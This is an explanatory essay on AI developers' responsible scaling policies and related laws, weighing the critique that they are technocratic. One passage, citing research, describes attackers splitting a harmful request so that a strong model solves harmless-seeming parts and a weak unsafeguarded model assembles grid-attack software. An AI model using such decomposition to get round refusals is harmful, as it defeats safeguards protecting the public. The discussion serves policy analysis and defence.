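# Responsible scaling policies and the charge of technocratic AI safety

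## What the safety frameworks are and what critics mean by technocratic

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for managing the risk of catastrophe from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. Under all three, the developer tests its new models for dangerous abilities and must guard the more dangerous ones more strictly. If it cannot guard a model well enough, it must not go ahead with the model.

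People with similar worries about AI disagree about the safety frameworks. Some see them as proof that AI safety work is more than a search for technical fixes, because it also builds organisations, procedures and eventually law. Others see them as the clearest case of technocratic thinking, because a company turns a question of public risk into test scores and filters that it chooses and assesses itself. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because the frameworks differ considerably and partly because "technocratic" covers at least three complaints, any of which could be valid without the others.

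### How a framework works

The frameworks concern catastrophes, which the developers defined roughly by scale. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2023) described them as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) uses the same dollar figure. Both companies address bias, misinformation and other everyday harms of chatbots in separate policies.

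The frameworks are built from if-then commitments, whose form Holden Karnofsky set out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, then safeguard Y must be in place. Part of the appeal is political. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, explained the idea to the public in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Someone who wants a moratorium on AI and someone who thinks the worry premature can both accept an if-then commitment, since development stops where dangerous abilities appear and continues where they do not. METR added the condition that the tests have to be accurate enough.

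Suppose a developer's only worry about a new model is that it will help someone make a biological weapon, an example adapted from METR.

The developer first describes how the model could lead to harm. METR reasoned that a person with enough training in biology could probably already build a dangerous weapon, so the danger lies in making that expertise widely available. A chatbot could do this by guiding a motivated novice through the laboratory work in place of an expert, which could lead to an outbreak.

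The next element is the capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the developer must do more. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explains how Google DeepMind finds one. The company traces the path to harm, then works out the minimal ability a model would need to play a part in it. For the novice, the threshold might be that the model significantly helps someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon. That is close to the wording Anthropic had in force in 2025, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists with other developers' wordings. OpenAI's threshold also covered novices and compared the help they get with the tools publicly available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compared it with a world without generative AI.

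All these thresholds are comparative. A model can contain a great deal of dangerous biological knowledge and stay below them if the novice could have got equally far without it. Whether a model crosses a threshold therefore depends heavily on the baseline, which Anthropic saw in 2023 could be abused. Its first policy ruled out counting other developers' models as part of the baseline, because each new model would then seem to add little, and the industry's models could become dangerous without any of them crossing a threshold.

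Then the developer tests the model. It uses indirect tests, because testing for the threshold itself would mean giving the model to a novice and waiting to see whether they built a weapon. For its 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, checked how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. A model may do badly on such tests only because the testers prompted it badly, so developers also promise to bring out its full ability. Anthropic in 2023 counted anything a model could do after further work costing less than 1% of its original training, and OpenAI promised to test copies it had tuned for the misuse in question. The tests also have to come early. Google DeepMind intends its "early warning evaluations" to raise the alarm while there is still time to prepare.

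The developer prepares safeguards against misuse and theft. To stop customers from misusing the model, it trains the model to refuse harmful requests, restricts who may use it and monitors what they do with it. To stop thieves, it protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can remove the refusals and run the model in private. Anthropic grouped both kinds of safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 required security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to get the weights, and it required experts to try hard to break the misuse filters before release.

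Anthropic itself pointed out that the analogy with biosafety is imperfect, because the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, while the higher ASLs were for models that nobody had yet built. The company therefore left ASL-4 undefined until it reached ASL-3, and described the procedure as "building the airplane while flying it". OpenAI instead graded the risk as low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them.

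In the last step, a company may have to withhold a product. If the developer in the example cannot stop users from getting help with weapons, it does not release the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot protect the weights, it secures them as well as it can and builds no more models of that kind until it can protect them. Anthropic formally committed to such a pause in 2023 and loosened the commitment in 2026. OpenAI's rule allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining with safeguards on was medium or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

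METR anticipated the objection that if cautious developers paused, reckless ones would race ahead. It suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue if it judged the risk from its rivals unacceptably high and had exhausted every other way of preventing that risk, including lobbying hard for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities explicitly that its own work was no longer safe. It is unclear whether any company would meet such a demanding condition.

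Not every framework has all of these parts. When METR compared twelve of them in December 2025, it looked for nine elements and found all nine in six frameworks: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi company. All twelve developers described safeguards for released models and wrote something about accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven committed to bringing out a model's full capabilities in testing. The framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer, has no capability thresholds or conditions for halting release or development, and deals largely with matters such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs. General praise or criticism of "the frameworks" is therefore likely to be wrong about some of them, and most of the argument concerns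 those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Where the frameworks came from

METR credits much of the idea to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Anthropic worked with METR on its own version, which took effect on 19 September 2023, and METR's essay followed a week later. The essay presented such policies as a first step that worried companies could take by themselves. Some readers feared that people would take this as an argument against regulation or an immediate global pause. A month after publishing the essay, METR edited it to say it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future".

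OpenAI published its framework, marked as a beta version, on 18 December 2023. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to write similar frameworks, among them Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". It would not develop or deploy a model if nothing could keep the risk below the threshold. The commitments were voluntary, and the companies had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish their frameworks.

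Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By METR's count in December 2025, twelve of them had published a framework. METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed none for Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI, among others. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Anthropic's framework had reached its ninth version by July 2026. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recorded new or fuller frameworks from five leading developers as legal deadlines approached. By then the frameworks were no longer purely voluntary, because California, New York and the European Union had started to require developers to write them, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced version 3.0.

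### What "technocratic" means here

The charge against the frameworks draws on an older criticism of computer science. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues listed five traps that researchers tend to fall into when they try to make algorithms fair, for instance in criminal justice. One, the solutionism trap, is failing to consider that the best answer to a problem may not be technical. Selbst and colleagues argued that researchers who start from the technology and work outwards never ask whether anyone should build it.

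Whether the frameworks fall into this trap is less obvious than it looks, because they include a commitment to pause. Declining to build a model is not a technical fix, and a developer that promises to pause has at least considered it. But the pause in a typical framework ends when the safeguards are ready. METR allowed for an indefinite pause if capabilities became extreme, but even then the developer would be waiting for progress on protective measures. The if-then form leaves out the question of whether society wants the model even if the safeguards work.

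"Sociotechnical" means concerning a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University gives an example from outside AI. After Hurricane Katrina, attention to the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood control system. But run-down public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths, and a better levee doesn't fix those problems. Someone taking a sociotechnical view of the flood would consider the levee, the services and the infrastructure together. Engineers in the tradition called system safety take the same approach to accidents, which they treat as failures of control across a whole organisation rather than failures of one component.

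"Technocratic" means treating a question of public risk as one for technical experts to settle by technical means. This is not the same as solutionism. A town whose residents vote to put up cameras when they would have done better to hire youth workers has perhaps been solutionist, but no experts imposed anything on it. A central bank is technocratic without being in love with gadgets. Critics of AI safety usually have both faults in mind, and a third besides. The Knight essay warns of technocratic practices that "fit the workflows and expertise of powerful entities", and its complaints concern how companies assess risk, where they look for it and who does the assessing. These come apart into three claims:

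- *The judgement claim:* tests take the place of judgement.
- *The location claim:* the framework places safety in the model, and not in organisations and society.
- *The insider claim:* insiders decide what risk is acceptable.

The judgement claim is that a test score settles the assessment of a model, leaving nobody to ask whether the score means what it seems to mean. It is not an objection to testing itself. Anthropic's first policy contains one threshold that fits this description and another that does not. A model would count as showing early signs of autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help, if it succeeded at 50% of a list of tasks, so the score alone determined the result. For biological weapons, a model had to "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophe, which requires somebody to decide what is substantial. METR found that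 xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft chose thresholds in words because they left it more flexibility.

The remedies for the critics' two claims conflict. *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists' early assessment of the Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks, criticises the thresholds as too vague to hold a company to anything and recommends putting numbers on them where possible. It also warns that developers with precise numbers may tick boxes when they should be thinking. But a framework that avoids the judgement claim by leaving room for discretion gives the company more power, which is the concern behind the insider claim.

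The location claim is about where a developer thinks danger comes from. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that its framework dealt with risks from powerful capabilities "at the model level". Anthropic, in a footnote to its first policy, described "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role" as important but out of scope. The claim has a weaker form, about where the safeguards are, and a stronger one, about which causes of harm the developer looks for at all. The frameworks' organisational measures count against only the weaker form. OpenAI set up a Safety Advisory Group and promised safety drills, and protecting model weights requires vetting and supervising staff. But a company can reorganise itself completely and still do so to guard against a danger that it traces only to its model's capabilities.

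The insider claim is about authority. "Insiders" are the developer's own people and any experts it chooses to consult, so outside advice does not by itself make the claim false. Anthropic planned in 2023 to work out its biological thresholds with leading biosecurity specialists, which may well have improved them, but a company that takes advice can also decline it. The same is true of input from governments under the Seoul commitments, where the words "as appropriate" leave companies a lot of discretion. The insider claim fails only if somebody the developer did not pick has the power to decide that a risk is too high and to enforce that decision.

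An arrangement can be open to some of these claims and not to others. For example, a law could have a public agency hold open hearings and then set a maximum score on a biology test, and bar companies from releasing any model that exceeds it. The insider claim is false of this law, because no company decides what risk is acceptable. The judgement claim and the location claim are true of it, because a score settles every case and only the model is tested. A company's directors could instead set no score limits, consider whatever their staff can find out, including how well hospitals would cope with an outbreak and whether their own engineers feel free to object, and then decide in private. Only the insider claim is true of this company. Anthropic moved some way towards this second arrangement in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which replaces fixed safety levels with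 reasoned arguments for a model's safety but still leaves the company to weigh whether the benefits justify the risk.

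## The case that the frameworks build institutions and lead to law

Defenders of the frameworks can concede that the tests and filters are technical. Their case rests on the institutions that have developed around the frameworks, both the staff who enforce safety policies and the laws that require companies to have them. Anthropic has made this case most fully. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it also described what it had hoped the first version would achieve and assessed the results.

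### What Anthropic hoped for

Anthropic had expected its policy to work in four ways. Inside the company it would be a "forcing function", because staff would treat the safeguards a model needed before launch as part of the launch and finish them sooner. Among developers it would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer, until policies like Anthropic's became industry standards or were written into law. The capability thresholds would help create agreement about the risks. When Anthropic reached one, it would add safeguards and use its test results to urge other companies and governments to require the same. Finally, some safeguards for the most capable models, such as filters that a hostile state could not break, looked too hard for a company to build alone. Anthropic hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help.

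All of these except the forcing function depend on persuading people outside the company, which counts against the view that the frameworks came from engineers looking for a technical fix. Persuasion is also where the policy did worst. Anthropic concluded that the policy had changed its own behaviour and its competitors', but had mostly failed to influence governments.

The best evidence for the forcing function comes from Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea of such policies with METR and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he identifies the main success as the filters against chemical and biological weapons, which are AI models that read users' questions and Claude's answers and block the dangerous ones. Inventing the filters was a research problem, but most of the work came afterwards. Engineers had to build them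 into the product and keep them cheap to run. Staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decide which customers could have an exemption. Partners that sell access to Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. The people involved reported to different managers, and many had other priorities. Karnofsky believes that without something very like the policy, Anthropic's models would have been easier to misuse.

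He also describes how having to publish puts some pressure on staff not to weaken the safeguards, though it doesn't forbid any particular change. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote a report for its board and the public on why its new safeguards were good enough. Since then, when someone has proposed changing a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

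This is an insider's testimony, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Anthropic credits its example for the similar filters other companies built, but those companies may have had their own reasons, such as fear of a scandal. Karnofsky himself is unsure that the filters deserved all the effort they got, and he calls the policy's effect on information security mixed. Still, his account makes it hard to argue that a filter is only software, because keeping one in place takes an organisation.

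The race to the top is harder to assess. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how it works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did follow Anthropic in adopting frameworks, but METR was promoting the idea to the whole industry at the time, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure on them.

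The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the race is worth winning. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic does most to raise other companies' safety standards when it leads, but that to lead it has to build powerful AI quickly, which makes everyone else hurry too. He argues that if the industry's best practice is still far from adequate, the influence isn't worth the added speed. Amodei acknowledges the tension but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. The two disagree mainly about how hard it is to make AI safe, and the spread of frameworks is little evidence either way.

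The thresholds did little to create agreement. Anthropic's models came close to some of them, but its tests could not show clearly whether the models had crossed them, so the company had a weak case for convincing others of the danger. Governments also did not help as Anthropic had hoped. In its announcement, Anthropic blames a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth. It also cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that nobody could yet reach the highest level of security for model weights, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

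### The offices and their powers

The frameworks also gave particular people authority over decisions that would otherwise belong to whoever runs the product. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the clearest case. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, and decides what unclear parts of the policy mean. The officer and the chief executive together approve each Risk Report, the assessment of overall risk that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with colleagues' criticisms of it.

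The Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect members of the company's board. At first, its role in the safety policy was mostly to receive information. Version 3.2, in April 2026, allowed it to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to reject reviewers Anthropic proposes, and required the company to brief it regularly. The Trust also has something like a veto when Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model largely because competitors' models would create the same danger anyway. In that case, the chief executive and the officer can't approve the Risk Report alone, and both the board and the Trust have to agree.

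The veto is well placed, since "others will do it anyway" is the excuse a company under commercial pressure is most likely to use. But the veto applies only if the comparison with competitors plays "a major role" in the decision. Because the officer interprets the policy, the officer probably decides when it does.

At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report without redactions, so many people inside the company could recognize a misleading public version. Until July 2026, every employee with regular clearance received the full version; most now get one with light redactions. Staff who suspect a breach of the policy can report it, anonymously or not, to the officer or to an executive who does not answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among those who can receive it. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the person who reported from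 retaliation, and to update the board every quarter. According to its change log, Anthropic added a way in early 2026 to ask informally whether something might be a violation. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

Such procedures do expose small failures. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic prompting techniques out of some others. A company without a policy would have had nothing to check itself against. But Anthropic wrote the rules, found the breaches itself, and judged that neither had made its models much less safe.

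OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less authority than Anthropic's officer. Under the 2023 version of OpenAI's framework, the leadership appoints the group's members. The group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do, but the leadership decides and can overrule the group. The board can reverse the leadership's decision. The group therefore ensures that someone makes the case for caution to the leadership.

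These arrangements are a good answer to the judgement claim, that tests replace judgement, because Anthropic's policy names the people who must weigh the evidence and gives others a chance to object. They also defeat the weaker form of the location claim, since much of the protection now lies in reporting lines and approvals. They do little to answer the claim that insiders decide what risk is acceptable. The Trust is the most independent of these bodies, but it belongs to Anthropic's own corporate structure. Nobody outside the company can use any of these procedures to stop a model, so the defenders need law to answer this claim.

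### Why Karnofsky expected the commitments to lead to regulation

Karnofsky says this was the plan from the start. He says he had three goals for such policies in 2023: to make developers work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and to build common knowledge about the risks. He writes that a voluntary pause by the companies was not a core goal, although many people assumed it was and therefore criticised the policies as unrealistic.

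Karnofsky's argument depends on how legislators behave. It is easier to pass a law requiring something that several companies already do, because nobody can then say that it is impossible or ruinous. Legislators can also cite a practice that companies have only endorsed. This can work even if companies are able to break their promises. Karnofsky expected voluntary practice to serve as a floor for regulation if the political will to reduce AI risk turned out to be strong, and thought it might be the best anyone could get if the will was weak.

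*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early defence of the policies, argues that voluntary action is not enough and that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. It expects the policies to make regulation easier, partly because they show governments what companies already do. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay that criticises the 2026 rewrite, quotes a promise that Anthropic attached to its escape clause in version 2, to "invest significantly" in making the case for regulation to the US government.

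So the theory behind the frameworks is political, and critics are wrong to say it leaves out government. It is less clear whether the theory escapes the charge of technocracy. In Karnofsky's experience, policymakers care enormously about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down. He now mainly hopes that companies will adopt more practices that reduce risk without slowing them down, and that the law will then require those practices. If that happens, companies and their safety experts will draw up the options and legislators will choose among them. A measure that would burden the companies heavily, such as not building a certain kind of model at all, may never become an option.

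### The laws that took up the frameworks

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Such a developer must publish a framework that covers much the same topics as the voluntary ones: how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it decides whether they are adequate before release, how it protects model weights, how it uses outside assessors, and who in the company makes sure the framework is followed. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

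The developer must also follow the framework it has published. A company that broke its own policy in 2024 risked embarrassment, but under SB 53 the state's attorney general can now seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. That sum is trivial for companies of this size, and because the law lets them choose the thresholds, a developer can limit its risk of a violation by promising little.

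New York's RAISE Act, after amendments that brought it close to California's law, also requires large developers to publish a framework. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. A signatory must define tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, explain which safeguards it will need at each tier, and proceed with a model only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. This is the if-then commitment almost unchanged, including the requirement to hold back. The company still writes the criteria for acceptable risk, but it must give the AI Office its full framework, and the European Commission can fine companies that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide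 turnover.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared American state bills with rules abroad and found four recurring measures, the first two being a safety framework and its publication. Anthropic says the principles behind the voluntary policies helped inform these laws, which is plausible given how closely the contents match. The match is weaker evidence for Karnofsky's larger hope. He observes that much of what recent laws require is having such a policy, and that no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions. This seems too harsh on the EU Code, which does call for companies to hold back when they find a risk unacceptable, but it is a fair description of the American laws.

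Anthropic meets its legal duties largely through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and still describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The two also differ on what counts as a catastrophic risk, because SB 53 defines the term and the policy uses it in its ordinary sense. The law has therefore adopted the form of the voluntary frameworks without necessarily making their most demanding promises enforceable, since a company can keep those promises in a separate voluntary document.

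### What Amodei asked for in 2026

By June 2026 Amodei thought laws requiring transparency were no longer enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him calling for regulation like that of cars, aeroplanes and drugs, with rigorous testing and a government able to block or reverse a release. Anthropic published an accompanying proposal for Congress. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. It named four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and AI that speeds up AI development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents the plan as an extension of California's and New York's laws, adding regular risk reports and independent evaluation.

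Amodei's November essay outlines five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two principles are a speed limit on using AI to improve AI and a broader effort to pace frontier development. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, gives the speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one. Amodei also suggested giving the government the power to block training or releases. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had meanwhile adopted its own 14-day wait.

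The first two principles recognisably derive from the frameworks. The speed limit differs because the wait would apply even if the new model passed every test. The proposed power to block matters most for the insider claim, because it would let an official whom the company did not choose make the final decision. If Congress passed such a law, the claim would no longer be true of American developers.

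Congress has not passed such a law. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence" in Washington. After the November essay, the White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic wants rules that suit itself. A draft bill of Anthropic's that leaked in October gave the charge some support. It would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not think it clearly better than passing nothing. In November Amodei took a different position, which Mowshowitz welcomed. He wrote that any federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes.

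### Whether the frameworks displaced a campaign for a slowdown

The most serious objection to this case comes from people who are at least as worried about AI as those who wrote the frameworks. They accept that the frameworks led to some law, but think the field would have achieved more with the same effort by asking governments to slow AI down.

Critics say the field had a choice in 2023. It could tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and press for immediate measures, such as limits on the computing power used in training, liability for harm, and a halt to building data centres. Or it could ask companies and governments to agree on what they would do later if tests showed danger. Most of the field chose the second. One critic estimates that about 60% of talent and funding moved to it, much of it to organisations that design the tests and to the companies' own safety teams.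 In the critics' view, both halves of the if-then commitment then failed. The tests never gave clear answers, and Anthropic, which had gone furthest in promising to pause, dropped the promise. Meanwhile, they say, few people were telling legislators plainly that AI might kill everyone, although in the critics' experience legislators who think this through want to prevent it.

A commenter on the essay about the 2026 rewrite argues that Anthropic blames its thresholds for failing to create agreement about the risks, but hardly tried to create it. In the commenter's view, Anthropic should have raised the alarm and asked for government action or a deal among the leading developers just as models were becoming dangerous enough for the thresholds to matter.

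Karnofsky blames the political climate. The frameworks appeared in 2023, when the prospects for strict regulation were close to their peak, and he had hoped for a growing consensus that did not come. He argues that the lack of political will counts even more heavily against an immediate slowdown, because governments that would not accept one conditional on evidence of danger were even less likely to accept one right away. An early pause might also have been a waste, since the models of 2023 posed little catastrophic risk and researchers have learned a lot from their successors. He doubts that a company could have forced a wider slowdown by stopping alone. He writes that stopping alone in today's climate would make Anthropic look deluded and encourage its rivals, and that a call for a truce is more credible from a company that is winning.

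Part of the disagreement is about how much effort the frameworks took up. Work on dangerous-capability tests began before the if-then commitments and has other uses, such as informing the public. By one staff member's count, only two or three METR employees had come from full-time jobs in technical safety research, although others can name about a dozen with earlier ties to the field. One critic at first thought that most safety work at Anthropic revolved around its responsible scaling policy, but later lowered the estimate to between 15% and 20%. These numbers are guesses, which hiring records and grant databases could improve. Any estimate would also need to account for what people would otherwise have done. An engineer who designs biology tests would probably have gone into other technical research, so the critics' case is stronger for the policy specialists, communicators and funders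 who could have run a political campaign.

The other part is about what legislators would have accepted. California came close to testing this. In 2024 the legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which required safety protocols and let the attorney general sue developers over catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which kept the published frameworks but dropped most of the liability. This favours Karnofsky, because the part that resembled existing company practice survived. But much of the industry had lobbied against SB 1047, and a critic can answer that the AI safety field might have overcome that opposition if it had put its money into politics.

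Each side also cites the European rules in its favor. To Karnofsky, the EU Code looks like a safety framework written into law. The critics reply that the AI Act behind it is direct regulation, because it imposes duties on every large developer now, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. The drafting history could help show whether officials took the idea of risk tiers from the companies' policies, and whether the companies would have resisted the tiers more strongly without already having their own.

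Events since September 2026 may be better evidence than either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the head of the company that wrote the first framework asked for the slower progress that critics had wanted all along. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically fast since the summer, which anyone can argue without a capability threshold. If Congress now limits the pace of AI progress, the critics can say that a direct request worked once someone important made it. Karnofsky's side will answer that legislators listened because the request came from a leading developer with years of published risk assessments behind it. Knowing what the legislators who changed their minds had read and whom they had met would help decide between those explanations. If Congress refuses Amodei's request, it will be hard to believe that a campaign with less standing could have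 succeeded in 2023.

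## The case that the frameworks reduce safety to technical tests

Much of the work of the safety officers, boards and advisory groups is deciding what a model's test results mean and whether its safeguards are good enough. Critics who take a sociotechnical view think this work is too narrow. Their complaint predates the frameworks. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, wrote in *Science* that the technical agenda then prevailing in AI safety was inadequate. Their editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), argues that only a sociotechnical approach can limit the dangers of advanced AI. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes this approach as placing AI's risks in the context of the broader systems it belongs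 to.

Lazar and Nelson could not have had the frameworks in mind, and some later critics whose arguments might apply to the frameworks did not discuss them either. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist moving into public policy, criticises research on making AI do what its makers want. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch and Yulu Pi of the University of Warwick criticise the thinking behind AI safety in general. These critics' arguments count against the frameworks only if someone can show the connection. The AI Now Institute, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and a 2026 study of corporate language all discuss the frameworks or their main parts directly. The essay that used Hurricane Katrina as its example falls in between, because it attacks if-then reasoning but mostly discusses governments' rules.

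### Whether a safety level measures risk

*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy as a measuring instrument. Social scientists often have to measure something they cannot observe. For example, they may estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend by feeding the person's criminal record and drug use into a statistical model, which produces a risk score. To assess catastrophic risk, Anthropic similarly converted an AI model's scores on dangerous tasks, the results of experts' attempts to misuse it and the circumstances of its use into an AI Safety Level. Kasirzadeh asks whether the level reflects the actual risk and whether different assessors would arrive at the same one, and finds six problems.

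One criticism is that Anthropic assessed each model by itself, although several models may be dangerous together. Suppose someone wants to write software that attacks a power grid. A strong model refuses the full request but solves the hard programming problems within it, because each looks harmless. A weak model without safeguards then combines the solutions. Both developers could truthfully report that their models had passed, since the strong model refuses and the weak one can't write the software alone. Kasirzadeh cites research showing that attackers can combine safe models in this way. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote that research, also co-wrote Google DeepMind's announcement of its framework, so the companies very likely knew about the problem.

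A trial that let novices use weaker models alongside the new one would catch some of these cases. It would miss Kasirzadeh's other example, in which automation spreads through many parts of society and the risks add up even though no single system poses a catastrophic threat. She suggests building simulators of how models interact, but warns against relying on them alone.

The policy also counted only devastation that a model directly causes. Kasirzadeh thinks this leaves out cases where AI contributes to a disaster through a long chain of events. The development of advanced models could start an international arms race, and the resulting cyber weapons could bring down critical infrastructure in several countries. Misinformation campaigns could gradually destroy trust in democratic institutions. Releasing a model can add to an arms race whatever the model scored on a biology test. In AlgorithmWatch's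 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp describe a similar chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, eroded democracies fail to coordinate, and humanity then cannot deal with a threat to its existence. They suspect that people who worry about the far future neglect such chains because shorter ones are easier to model, though they admit that this needs empirical research.

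Both problems support the stronger form of the location claim, which is about the causes of harm a developer looks for. Anthropic acknowledged the gap in its footnote about "broader societal processes" but did not address it. A defender can answer that one document does not have to cover everything. Kasirzadeh partly agrees, since one of her three remedies is to keep the frameworks and add others alongside them. The other two are to revise the frameworks with a wider range of experts and to build them into regulation. She also concedes that predicting long-term indirect effects is enormously complex, and it is hard to see how a company could set a threshold for an effect it cannot predict.

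Her other four problems have more to do with measurement. Anthropic's safety levels had no upper limit, unlike the American biosafety levels, which stop at four. Kasirzadeh feared that this would let the company put off the hardest questions while giving the impression that safeguards could always keep up with capabilities. She also found no rigorous justification for the numbers in the definition of catastrophe. Choosing between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths as the threshold depends partly on how one values human life, and a company could argue for the higher number to avoid stricter rules.

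Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, finds only the problems they think of. They cannot try every possible input, and people may use the model differently after its release. Finally, a developer may wrongly give a dangerous model a low safety level, and Kasirzadeh saw no adequate mechanism for holding the developer responsible. She suggested tying a developer's financial obligations to the accuracy of its classifications. California's law does not go that far, since a company that follows its framework and honestly misjudges a model would probably escape a penalty.

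Kasirzadeh's analysis establishes that people made important judgements before the testing began, about what counts as a catastrophe and which causes to look for, and that a safety level conceals those judgements. This is more than a minor variant of the judgement claim, because it applies even when a framework leaves the final decision to people. Her analysis does not establish that tests replace judgement, since several of her remedies would add measurement, through simulators, longer testing and formal verification (proving mathematically that software behaves as specified). Her points about the death toll and accountability also support the insider claim, since in both cases the developer decides something that affects everyone else.

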